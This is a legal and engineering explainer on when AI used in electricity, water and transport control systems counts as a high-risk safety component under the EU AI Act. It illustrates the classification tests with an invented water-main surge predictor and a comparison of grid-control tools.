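# AI as a safety component in critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act: electricity, water, transport and telecoms

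## Control systems, safety functions and how the AI Act is built

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest requirements, short of a ban, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is, roughly, a part whose job is to prevent or limit harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property. From 2 December 2027, such systems must meet requirements on matters such as reliability and cybersecurity before companies can sell them, and the operators who use them also have duties.

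The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) trace the rule to Recital 55 of the Act, which justifies it on the grounds that a malfunction in one of these systems could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. How likely such harm is depends on where the AI is placed among the other equipment.

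### From sensor to control room

In a water pumping station, sensors measure pressure, flow and the level in a tank. Their signals go to a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the outputs, repeating this cycle many times a second. The program switches the pump on when the level falls to two metres and off when it reaches four.

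A water company may run hundreds of these stations, most of them with nobody on site. Supervisory software, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects the readings over radio, fibre or mobile links, stores them and raises alarms. Operators in a control room watch the screens and can start a pump from there or change a set point, such as the two metres or the four metres. Power grids, gas networks and district heating follow the same pattern with different machinery, and so do many traffic signals. Engineers call these computers and networks operational technology (OT), as distinct from office IT, and a fault in them can move water, current or vehicles.

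AI can be used at any level of a control system. A program that forecasts tomorrow's water demand helps a planner, who has hours to review the forecast. A model that flags odd readings alerts an operator, who may have minutes to respond. A model wired to a pump's motor starter acts on its own, so nobody has time to catch its mistakes.

### Why protection stands apart from everyday control

Everyday control keeps a process within its normal range. Protection takes the plant to a safe state when control has failed, by stopping a pump, opening a circuit breaker or shutting a gas valve. Engineers give protection its own sensors and logic because a shared part that fails can disable both functions. For example, if a tank's level sensor sticks at three metres while the pump is running, the controller keeps filling the tank. An overflow cut-out that reads the same sensor doesn't act, because it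 also receives a reading of three metres.

Some invented numbers show how much independence matters. If the control system fails dangerously once in ten years and an independent cut-out fails to act one time in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If the two share a sensor, and that sensor causes one in five of the control failures, the cut-out is certain to fail in those cases too, and the tank overflows about once in 48 years. Even with a perfect program in the cut-out, the tank would overflow once in 50 years.

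Faults are also usually easier to notice in a control system, which runs all the time, than in a protective function, which may wait years for an emergency. Until then, a failed protective function looks the same as a working one. Operators therefore test protective functions on a schedule and prefer them to be simple and rarely changed. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that a protective function will work when needed. It developed around switches, relays and programs that an engineer can read line by line. A learned model does not fit it easily, because the model's behaviour comes from training data.

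### The example pump unit

An invented device makes the legal and engineering questions easier to follow. Water in a long main has momentum. When a valve snaps shut, the moving column stops and a pressure wave runs back along the pipe, an effect called water hammer. The textbook estimate of the pressure rise is

Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in the speed of the flow. With 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second and a flow that drops by one metre per second, the rise is a million pascals, or 10 bar. Many distribution mains carry less than that in normal service. A surge of this size can burst the pipe, and the low pressure that follows can draw dirty groundwater in through cracks.

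The example pump unit is an AI system that reads pressure and flow sensors on a drinking-water main and stops the pump when it predicts a damaging surge. Its facts stay fixed from here on:

- The operator is a water company that its Member State has identified as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, a 2022 EU law on keeping essential services running.
- A dangerous surge threatens the main once a year.
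- A conventional pressure switch stands beside the unit. It cuts power to the pump when the pressure passes a fixed limit.
- So does a mechanical relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the water itself forces it open.

The company that develops and sells the unit is the provider, in the Act's vocabulary, and the water company is the deployer.

The switch on the main can act only once the pressure has risen, but an AI model that detects the run-up to a surge could stop the pump earlier. The model could also fail in two ways. If it misses a surge, the main still has to rely on the switch and the valve. If it stops the pump unnecessarily, customers may lose supply, and the abrupt change in flow can itself send a pressure wave down the pipe.

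### Safety and cybersecurity

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidental harm, such as from a worn part, a programming error or unforeseen weather, and "cybersecurity" to mean protection against deliberate interference. The methods differ because accidents happen at rates that engineers can estimate, while attackers pursue a goal. The figure of one overflow in 1,000 years assumes that control and protection fail independently, but an intruder who can reach both can make them fail together at the worst moment.

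An intruder attacking the example main might enter the supervisory network and alter the flow readings sent to the AI unit, so that its prediction stays below the alarm level. Data altered to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial input. If the intruder then closes a valve remotely, the unit does not respond to the resulting surge, and the cybersecurity incident becomes a safety failure. Whether the pipe bursts then depends on the older devices. The pressure switch still works if it has its own sensing and wiring, and the relief valve has no software or network connection for the intruder to reach. Engineers adopted this separation to protect against accidents, but it is also a good defence against attackers, provided that nobody has since connected the separate parts to the same network for convenience.

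The European Commission's draft follows Recital 55 and excludes AI that operators use solely for cybersecurity from the definition of a safety component. Its examples include an AI honeypot (a decoy that draws attackers in) and a tool that helps detect unauthorised access. A program that only guards the water company's network against intruders is therefore not a safety component. The pump unit can be one and, if it is high-risk, must itself withstand attack.

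The Commission counts only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure as safety components. This gives providers a workable test, but it leaves some software outside the high-risk class even though physical safety partly depends on it. An intrusion detector that misses an intruder, for example, can arguably contribute to a burst water main just as a faulty pump unit can.

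### Risk classes and the two routes to high-risk status

The Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems, the next level, are legal if they meet the Act's requirements. Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves systems with minimal or no risk largely unregulated. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter.

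These rules apply to a device only if it is an AI system. According to the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, which not all automated software does. The pump unit meets this definition because its prediction is learned, while the pressure switch, which applies one fixed limit, does not.

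An AI system can then become high-risk through the product route or through the listed-use route.

The product route is Article 6(1), read with Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes those on radio equipment, cableways, civil aviation and rail. It covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or is itself such a product, if that law requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body). The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, but almost none of the Act applies directly to those in Section B, for which the requirements are to be introduced through each sector's own legislation.

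The listed-use route is Article 6(2), read with Annex III, which names areas of use such as education, employment and law enforcement. Point 2, on critical infrastructure, covers AI systems that a provider intends as safety components for managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or for supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission counts six use cases there. Road traffic is the only form of transport among them, so railways and aircraft fall outside point 2. The Commission also infers from the Act's reference to the CER Directive that a system is high-risk under this point only if a critical entity uses it. The example operator is a critical entity, so its pump unit could still be high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm.

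A pump is also a machine, so an AI unit sold as a safety part for pumps in general could fall under the product route through machinery law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. One of its amendments moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The amended Article 43(3) settles which assessment procedure a provider follows when a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, but it has no equivalent sentence for Section B. The example avoids this overlap by assuming that the supplier markets the unit for drinking-water mains, so the rule to test it against is Annex III point 2. A real supplier would need legal advice on the overlap.

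### When the duties start

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The 2026 amendments delayed the Annex III date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I date by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that they made the change because standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and Member States were slow to set up supervisory authorities. Standards matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one with official EU status, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, each provider has to work out what the general wording means and defend its own interpretation.

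Most of the standards for high-risk AI are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, in its version of 21 October 2026, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 a single harmonised standard appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, while the rest were still in development. At that point the supplier of the pump unit still had no standard for how robust or secure the model must be.

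Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the application date only if its design later changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a type and model on the market before that date may keep selling further units of that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A pump unit first sold in November 2027 could in principle still be sold on those terms in 2035. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline might apply to some municipal waterworks, depending on whether they count as public authorities. For suppliers of learned software, the most important open question in the transitional rules may be whether retraining a model on a new year of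 data changes its design, which neither the article nor the recital addresses.

The Commission's guidelines on classification are also late. Article 6(5), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, required them by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and businesses could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date in its article *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

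By early December there was no sign that the Commission had adopted the guidelines. Its help page, *Critical Infrastructure*, still refers to "draft Guidelines", and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, does not include a final version in its list of official developments. Even if adopted, the guidelines would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is still the most detailed account of how the Commission would classify real systems. It appeared seven weeks before Parliament and Council signed the 2026 amendments, which rewrote the definition of a safety component, so some of its examples may change.

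## What counts as a safety component

Under Annex III point 2, an AI system in one of the listed infrastructure sectors is high-risk only if its provider intends it to be used as a safety component. Article 3(14) defines that term for the whole Act. In July 2026 Parliament and Council amended the definition and added three paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) narrows the term, Article 6(1b) partly widens it again, and Article 6(1c) concerns only the product route.

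### Purpose or dangerous failure

A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function for the product or AI system that contains it. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", even if it has no safety function.

The 2024 text did not define "safety function". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property. The words about dangerous failure did not change. According to Recital 7 of the amending law, the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. Under the same recital, the provider determines the purpose, and an AI system does not gain a safety function merely by operating inside a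 regulated product.

Providers state the purpose in their instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation, so a supplier might try to avoid the high-risk class by wording these documents carefully. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, terms of service that exclude high-risk uses have no effect if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. A supplier whose brochure shows the pump unit preventing a burst water main could not avoid that class by calling the unit an efficiency tool in the small print.

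Careful wording does even less to keep a system from meeting the dangerous-failure test. The European Commission's draft chapter on products bases this test on the system's architecture and the effects of each way it can fail. Failures include missed detections, false alarms, late outputs, loss of availability and drift (a gradual change in the system's performance). Endangerment means an increase in hazard, for example when the AI leaves a machine in an unsafe state or blocks a protective response. Financial loss, reputational damage, a minor drop in service and a purely theoretical possibility of failure do not count.

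The chapter's clearest example is an AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Although saving fuel is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. An AI system that only schedules the heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would reduce comfort or waste money.

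### The exclusion for optimisation and convenience

The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems that operators use "solely" for purposes unrelated to safety, namely convenience, quality control, automation, help for users, and better performance or a more efficient service. A system that automatically stops a pump to prevent a burst is not excluded, because this use of automation is safety-related. A system that saves energy for most of the day but also stops the pump when it predicts a surge is not excluded either, because it is not used "solely" for non-safety aspects.

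Under Article 6(1b), however, an AI system is still a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", even when its operator uses it purely for efficiency. The fuel-saving AI in the gas appliance therefore remains a safety component under the amended Act.

For most systems, Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) add little to Article 3(14). A pure optimiser has no protective purpose, so it could only ever have qualified as a safety component because its failure would be dangerous, and Article 6(1b) still allows this. The two provisions may change the result where only property is at risk. Suppose an AI scheduler buys electricity when prices are low, and a fault in the scheduler could destroy a pump by running it dry, without endangering anyone. The scheduler would qualify under Article 3(14), which covers danger to property. But Article 6(1a) excludes it as an optimiser, and Article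 6(1b) refers to "health and safety" without mentioning property. Read literally, Article 6(1b) would leave the scheduler out, but the scheduler would qualify if "health and safety" were read as shorthand for the full phrase in Article 3(14). Recital 7 does not settle which reading is correct.

Parliament had proposed changing the safety-component rules in Article 6 and moving all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B. The move would have largely exempted products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. In a negotiating paper of April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded no support among national delegations for such a radical change. The final law moved only machinery to Section B, but it did change Article 6.

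### When the new paragraphs start to apply

Article 3 belongs to Chapter I, which has applied since February 2025, so the amended definition has been law since 27 July 2026. Article 6 belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III, most of which does not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the new paragraphs. The Annex III duties begin eight months earlier, so in the meantime infrastructure suppliers would have those duties without the exclusion for optimisers.

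The amending law supports an earlier date for infrastructure. Its new Article 113(c) applies Section 1, apart from Article 6(5), from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It sets no separate date for Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b). Article 6(1a) extends beyond products, because it opens with the words "For the purposes of this Regulation, including paragraph 1". The tracker's date would make sense if Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) both concerned only the product route, as paragraph 1 does. August 2028 is right for Article 6(1c), which concerns only products.

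The sensible reading of Article 113(c) is that all the rules for classifying Annex III systems start to apply together on 2 December 2027. The provision is arguably circular, because the date depends on whether a system is high-risk, and Article 6(1a) helps to decide that. But even if a court chose the later date, few systems would be classified differently in the meantime, because a system used only for optimisation already lacks a safety function under Article 3(14).

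### Recital 55

The Act also describes safety components specifically for infrastructure, in the European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. They are systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". The recital's examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Water mains and data centres can operate without these systems, but less safely.

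The word "directly" excludes systems that reduce danger only through the actions of other people or systems. For example, a demand forecast may help a planner avoid overloading a water main, but it affects the pipe only through the planner, the operators and the control system.

In its draft, the European Commission focuses on the physical integrity of the infrastructure and says little about the recital's alternative, the direct protection of people. For example, an AI system might shut off a dosing pump before it puts too much chlorine into drinking water. An overdose would endanger the people who drink the water but leave the pipes intact. The recital covers this system, but the draft's general test arguably does not. The Commission probably did not intend this gap, because its high-risk examples include a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, where the main danger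 is also to health.

The recital's cybersecurity exclusion applies only to components intended solely for cybersecurity. It does not cover an anomaly detector that monitors network traffic and also stops the pump when pressure readings look dangerous, because that detector also has a safety role. The European Commission notes, in a footnote to its chapter on products, that the exclusion is limited to critical infrastructure. It accepts that a cybersecurity component of a product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property.

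An AI filter that blocks suspicious commands sent to the pumps is harder to classify. If it wrongly blocks an emergency stop, its failure endangers the water main. The recital excludes the filter because its only purpose is cybersecurity, but Article 6(1b) contains no such exception. A provider who treats the filter as outside the high-risk class is relying on the recital over the article. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let recitals override them.

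### The backup alarm and the AI that runs the plant

Taken literally, the phrase "not necessary in order for the system to function" can oddly exclude AI systems whose failure would be dangerous. Suppose the water company also buys an AI speed controller, which adjusts the pump every few seconds to hold the pressure steady, and the station cannot run without it. The AI alarm fits the recital because the station can run without it, but the controller does not, even though a fault in the controller could stop the flow abruptly and cause the surge that the alarm is meant to detect.

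Under Article 3(14), by contrast, the controller is a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. Article 6(1b) confirms this where the danger is to health and safety.

There are still two reasonable arguments for excluding the controller. One relies on the wording of Annex III, which covers systems "intended to be used as safety components", since nobody buys a speed controller for protection. But Article 6(1) uses nearly the same phrase for products, and the Commission accepts that fuel-saving AI in a gas appliance can qualify there because its failure could be dangerous. It is hard to see why the phrase should require a protective purpose in Annex III but not in Article 6(1).

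The other argument is that the recital deals specifically with infrastructure, while Article 3(14) defines the term for the whole Act. This is partly persuasive, because courts read general definitions in context. However, the recital's reason for the high-risk classification is the harm a failure could cause, which applies to the controller at least as strongly as to the alarm.

The European Commission takes the narrower view in its draft. It would classify an AI system as a safety component of critical infrastructure "only if" the system performs one of six safety functions. This appears to exclude systems that qualify only because their failure would be dangerous. The Commission's examples are less strict. It lists AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, although such a system manages everyday traffic and doesn't just act as a backup. The Commission published the draft before Article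 6(1b) became law and will have to account for that paragraph in the final version.

Under Article 6(1b) and the second half of Article 3(14) of the amended Act, the AI that runs the plant is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed this reading, but a supplier who relies on the draft to keep such a controller out of the high-risk class is taking a legal risk.

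### The six safety functions

The table pairs each function in the Commission's draft with an invented AI system on the example water main.

| Safety function | What it could be on the example main |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and detecting situations that may directly lead to harm | A model that recognises the run-up to a surge and sounds an alarm |
| Detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglect may directly lead to harm | A model that reports a sticking relief valve |
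| Preventing harm | A model that keeps the pump from starting while a valve downstream is shut |
| Controlling or limiting harm | A model that slows the pump as the pressure climbs |
| Mitigating the consequences of a dangerous condition | A model that stops the pump once a surge has begun |
| Controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function | A model that checks in real time whether the pressure switch is working |

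The list is broad enough to include several systems that only monitor and report. A provider cannot take a system out of the class simply by requiring a human to approve its output. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, with no effect on whether a system falls within an Annex III use. Splitting the software does not take it out of the class either. If one module predicts the surge and another sends the stop command, the Commission assesses them as a single AI system.

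Two other limits are less clear. The draft excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of rights, or to prevent "any damages caused by third parties". Read literally, the third-party exclusion would cover an AI camera system that keeps saboteurs away from a substation. Yet the European Commission's help page on critical infrastructure lists AI for physical perimeter protection as high-risk. The final guidelines will need to explain which third parties the Commission means.

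In one sentence of the draft, the Commission also writes that anyone deciding whether a system is a safety component should consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. It does not explain how much weight this deserves. Considering backups makes sense for systems that qualify only because their failure could endanger people, since the consequences of a failed speed controller depend on what else protects the pipe. If the relief valve reliably catches every surge that the controller can cause, the controller's failure may endanger nobody.

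A test that excludes any AI system with a backup is a poor fit for systems whose purpose is protection. Engineers give most protective functions an independent backup, so the high-risk rules would mainly apply to AI in badly designed plants. A provider also has to classify its product before selling it, often without knowing which backups each customer has. Recital 55 describes a safety component as something the plant could run without, which is hard to reconcile with excluding a protective system because it is an extra layer. The argument for the test is that the AI matters less where other devices do the same job.

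### Use by a critical entity

The European Commission's draft would also require that a critical entity use an AI system for the system to be high-risk under point 2. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that the same system is outside the rule when a company that is not a critical entity uses it, so two identical pump units on identical mains could have different legal status.

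The Commission begins its argument with Article 3(62) of the AI Act, which takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the CER Directive. Under that directive, governments identify the operators whose services matter most, and those operators must then assess and reduce their vulnerabilities. It is reasonable to suppose that lawmakers who borrowed the directive's vocabulary also wanted its selection of operators. Requiring this identification would also keep the high-risk class close to its stated reason, large-scale harm. Few people would call a burst main at a village cooperative with 200 customers a large-scale emergency. An operator also usually knows whether its government has identified it, whereas deciding whether a particular pump is "critical" takes judgement.

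The CER Directive's wording suggests that infrastructure can be critical even if no government has identified its operator as a critical entity. The directive, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines critical infrastructure as an asset, facility, network or system, or part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". This definition does not require the operator to have been identified. The same list defines resilience as "a critical entity's ability" to withstand incidents, so the drafters named critical entities where they meant them. Recital 55 of the AI Act likewise refers to the directive's annex for the types of digital infrastructure it covers, without mentioning identified operators.

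The condition also fits poorly with the rest of the classification. As the European Commission explains elsewhere in the draft, a provider classifies a system by its intended purpose before putting it on the market. But the condition depends on whether a government has identified the buyer, which may be confidential and can change after the sale. The draft is inconsistent about this condition, since one paragraph requires the system to be "used by" an identified entity, while the sector sections require it to be "intended to be used" by one. The difference matters to a supplier that aims its product at small utilities and then sells one to a large utility.

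The Commission answers that nobody has to disclose anything. Suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all their customers, and a critical entity can demand compliance in its tender documents without revealing why. This may work in practice, because large utilities already put security conditions in their contracts. But the fact that suppliers could work under the condition does not establish that the Act contains it.

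On balance, the condition has weak support in the Act's text. It is a defensible way to limit the rule to important infrastructure, but a court could reasonably find that Parliament and Council already set the limit with "necessary for an essential service". A supplier would be unwise to rely on this condition alone to skip the high-risk requirements, especially if it sells to utilities whose status it does not know.

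The condition would also make an EU-wide rule depend on how quickly each government acts. Member States had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Implements New Critical Infrastructure Risk System*. There appears to be no public record of how many they have identified or which governments met the deadline. Under the Commission's reading, a pump unit that might be high-risk in one country would not be high-risk in a neighbouring country that had not yet identified any water companies as critical entities. This is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's statement in the draft that classification under Annex III has uniform effect in all Member States.

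### Why the Article 6(3) exemption rarely helps

Article 6(3) exempts systems that are on the Annex III list but pose no significant risk of harm. A supplier might hope to use it by showing that the relief valve would prevent a burst even if the AI failed. The exemption does not work that way. In the amended article, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, it applies where a system meets at least one of four conditions:

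- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that is relevant to a use on the Annex III list.

The European Commission treats these conditions as exhaustive and reads them narrowly. It does not accept a separate argument that the risk is small, so the relief valve is irrelevant here.

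The conditions suit software that helps officials and managers with files, such as the Commission's examples of sorting school applications by grade level and finding duplicate documents in a visa file. A surge predictor is different because it evaluates live data, which is more than a procedural task. It also detects patterns in water pressure rather than in people's decisions, and it does not improve work a human has already finished.

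The Commission would accept only general background information as preparation. A system that recommends a specific action, such as "stop pump 3", plays too large a part in the decision to meet the condition on preparatory tasks. Providers of systems that only advise an operator would be more tempted to rely on this condition than on any of the others.

Some control-room software could meet one of the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3). For instance, an AI tool that converts old inspection reports into a searchable format performs a narrow procedural task. But the tool does not protect the water main, and its failure endangers nobody, so it is not a safety component and does not need the exemption. Article 6(3) therefore makes little difference for infrastructure, because a system harmless enough to meet its conditions usually falls outside the definition of a safety component in Article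 3(14).

### Classifying the example pump unit

The example unit stops the pump on a drinking-water main when it predicts a damaging surge. A pressure switch and a relief valve serve as backups.

1. The unit is an AI system, because its prediction is learned.

2. Its purpose is to prevent a burst, which would damage property and could let dirty groundwater into the supply. That is a safety function under Article 3(14), and this is enough to make the unit a safety component. On the Commission's list, it detects a dangerous situation and prevents harm.

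3. The unit may also qualify through dangerous failure, by missing a surge or by stopping the pump unnecessarily. How dangerous these failures are depends on the two older devices, but the unit's protective purpose makes it unnecessary to settle that.

4. Article 6(1a) does not exclude the unit. Even if the supplier also advertises lower wear on the pump, the operator does not use the unit solely for efficiency.

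5. The unit fits Recital 55. It acts directly on the pump to protect the pipe, the main can carry water without it, and it has no cybersecurity purpose. It also closely resembles the recital's own example of water pressure monitoring.

6. The backups leave some doubt under the draft guidelines, because the switch or the valve might prevent the harm. The better view is that they do not change the result. The unit's purpose is still protection, and the switch can act only after the pressure has risen.

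7. The unit is for the supply of drinking water, which is on the Annex III list, and its operator is a critical entity. It therefore meets the Commission's extra condition, whether or not the Act really contains one.

8. None of the four conditions in Article 6(3) applies, since the unit makes a live assessment and acts on it.

The pump unit is therefore high-risk, and the duties apply from 2 December 2027 unless the transitional rules for older models exempt it. The unit would probably still be high-risk if it had only an alarm and no automatic stop, because detecting a dangerous situation is one of the six functions. If it were sold to a water company that no government has identified as critical, it would fall outside the rule on the Commission's reading of the Act, but not on the plainer reading.

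## Electricity: anomaly detectors and forecasts in the control room

The example pump unit acts on its own to protect a pipe. Most AI in electricity control rooms only forecasts or warns, and a person decides what to do. These tools are harder to classify, and the Commission's draft guidelines treat some that look almost alike in opposite ways.

### Frequency, voltage and line loading

Grid operators mainly watch three quantities. The first is frequency, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe. It falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, and power plants correct small deviations automatically within seconds.

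Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. A lightly loaded power line produces reactive power and a heavily loaded one absorbs it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little current. Conventional power plants adjust their reactive power continuously, and operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb it.

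Line loading matters because a line heats up as it carries more current. Under the N-1 principle, operators try to run the grid so that if any one line or power plant fails, everything else stays within limits. When a line nears its limit, they can ask power plants to change their output. They can also use topology control, which means reconnecting circuits inside substations so that the power takes other routes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that even a small test grid offers a very large number of switching actions. Software that can search them quickly is therefore attractive.

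### Where operators use AI now

Forecasting is the most established use. In an assessment of AI in smart grids covered by the trade outlet Enlit, only forecasts of demand and renewable generation reached the highest level of technological maturity. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, mentions automated energy trading and drones that help maintain overhead lines.

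The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, collected data from the distribution operators that run local networks. It wanted a first overview of how they were implementing the AI Act (*How AI is shaping EU electricity grids*, Curro, Andreadou and colleagues, 2025). For transmission operators, ENTSO-E's page lists uncertainty about the meaning of "safety component" among the obstacles to using AI.

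AI that recommends switching is newer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room. GridOptions recommends remedial actions, and the operators keep full control.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step towards language-model agents that turn an engineer's request into grid simulations and summarise the results. The paper treats human oversight as an AI Act requirement because grids are critical infrastructure. But the Act requires it only for high-risk systems, and a tool for planning studies is probably not one. The EU is also backing AI.grids, a project to develop models for grid management, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU roadmap says digital energy tools could cut consumer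 costs* (June 2026).

### Similar tools, different classifications

The European Commission gives several electricity examples based on its draft guidelines. The most instructive concern tools that detect or predict problems and leave the response to people.

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Stability detector: finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond its role in these critical functions |
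| Outage warning: tells the control centre that an outage is coming, so that operators can switch loads | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act itself |
| Data analysis: finds anomalies in operating data, for example to improve operations later | No | It only enriches human decisions |
| Imbalance forecast: predicts gaps between supply and demand, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |
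| Demand forecast: helps to optimise the grid | No | Other equipment handles the core safety functions |

Whether the AI acts or merely advises cannot be the dividing line, because the stability detector only supports decisions.

The Commission also excludes the outage warning because it is "not essential for the safe operation of the system". Hardly anything in Recital 55 would meet that standard, since the recital describes safety components as things infrastructure can run without.

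The Commission's remaining argument is that a mistaken warning does not create an outage. This is usually true, but a missed warning is more serious. Operators who rely on the tool may not be looking for the outage it misses, and the Commission itself counts missed detections among the failures that matter in its chapter on products.

A distinction based on potential harm would make more sense. A local outage may inconvenience people without endangering them, but a grid that loses stability can black out a whole country. Excluding the outage warning would be reasonable if it covered only small local faults, but the Commission does not limit the example to those. Switching loads to prevent an outage is also hard to distinguish from deciding how to distribute load.

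Timing explains more of the examples. When engineers use an analysis to improve next year's operations, an error in it cannot make them miss an emergency in progress, and a planner has hours to question a demand forecast.

The imbalance forecast is a closer case. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead grid operators and traders, affect grid stability and so lead to a malfunction in the electricity supply, but it excludes the tool because the link to harm is not direct. The forecast has no protective purpose, so it can be a safety component only if its failure endangers people or property. Usually it won't, because operators hold reserves to absorb forecasting errors. But if the same forecast also determines how much reserve they buy, one error could cause a shortage and leave too little reserve to cover it. The Commission relies on the word "directly", which appears in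 Recital 55 but not in the dangerous-failure test in Article 3(14).

No single rule fits all the examples. The closest is that a tool is high-risk if operators use its output in real time to decide on protective action, and a missed or wrong output could mean they don't take that action. This rule covers the stability detector and leaves out the data analysis and ordinary forecasts, but it would also cover many outage warnings, which the Commission excludes.

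The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change. A supplier of real-time outage warnings should therefore be cautious about relying on the exclusion, unless its customers' operators could spot the same danger in time without the AI.

### Too broad or too narrow?

Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, asked the Commission to limit the high-risk class to AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply and to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". It argued that a broader reading would add compliance work without adding safety. It said the documentation and logging duties could make some projects unprofitable, and that operators might shut down useful algorithms because they lacked the staff to comply. It also asked whether a company that uses its own high-risk AI internally becomes both provider and deployer.

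If a small network company retires a useful fault detector to avoid the paperwork, its grid may become less safe. This risk should be taken seriously, but mainly as a reason to make the duties cheaper to meet, because a tool is no less dangerous when it is expensive to document.

Eurelectric's *Strategic Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector* (2025), a response to a later consultation, based its case on the law and asked for the narrower scope "as originally intended" in Recital 55. The recital supports a narrower scope for tools that protect only indirectly, but less so for tools whose failure is dangerous, because the definition in Article 3(14) expressly covers those.

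ENTSO-E, which represents the transmission operators, emphasised different points in its response to the same consultation. It asked for AI safety standards tailored to critical infrastructure, clear liability rules for control-room AI, and simulators in which operators could train with AI tools and validate them. Companies that run a national grid have good reason to want common standards, because without them each would have to judge every supplier's claims alone.

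Some researchers and stakeholders think the class is already too narrow. According to *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, an article from the Florence School of Regulation, they often object that the class may leave out demand-side management, in which software shifts consumption to times when electricity is cheap or plentiful. The article predates the 2026 amendments, but the objection still applies.

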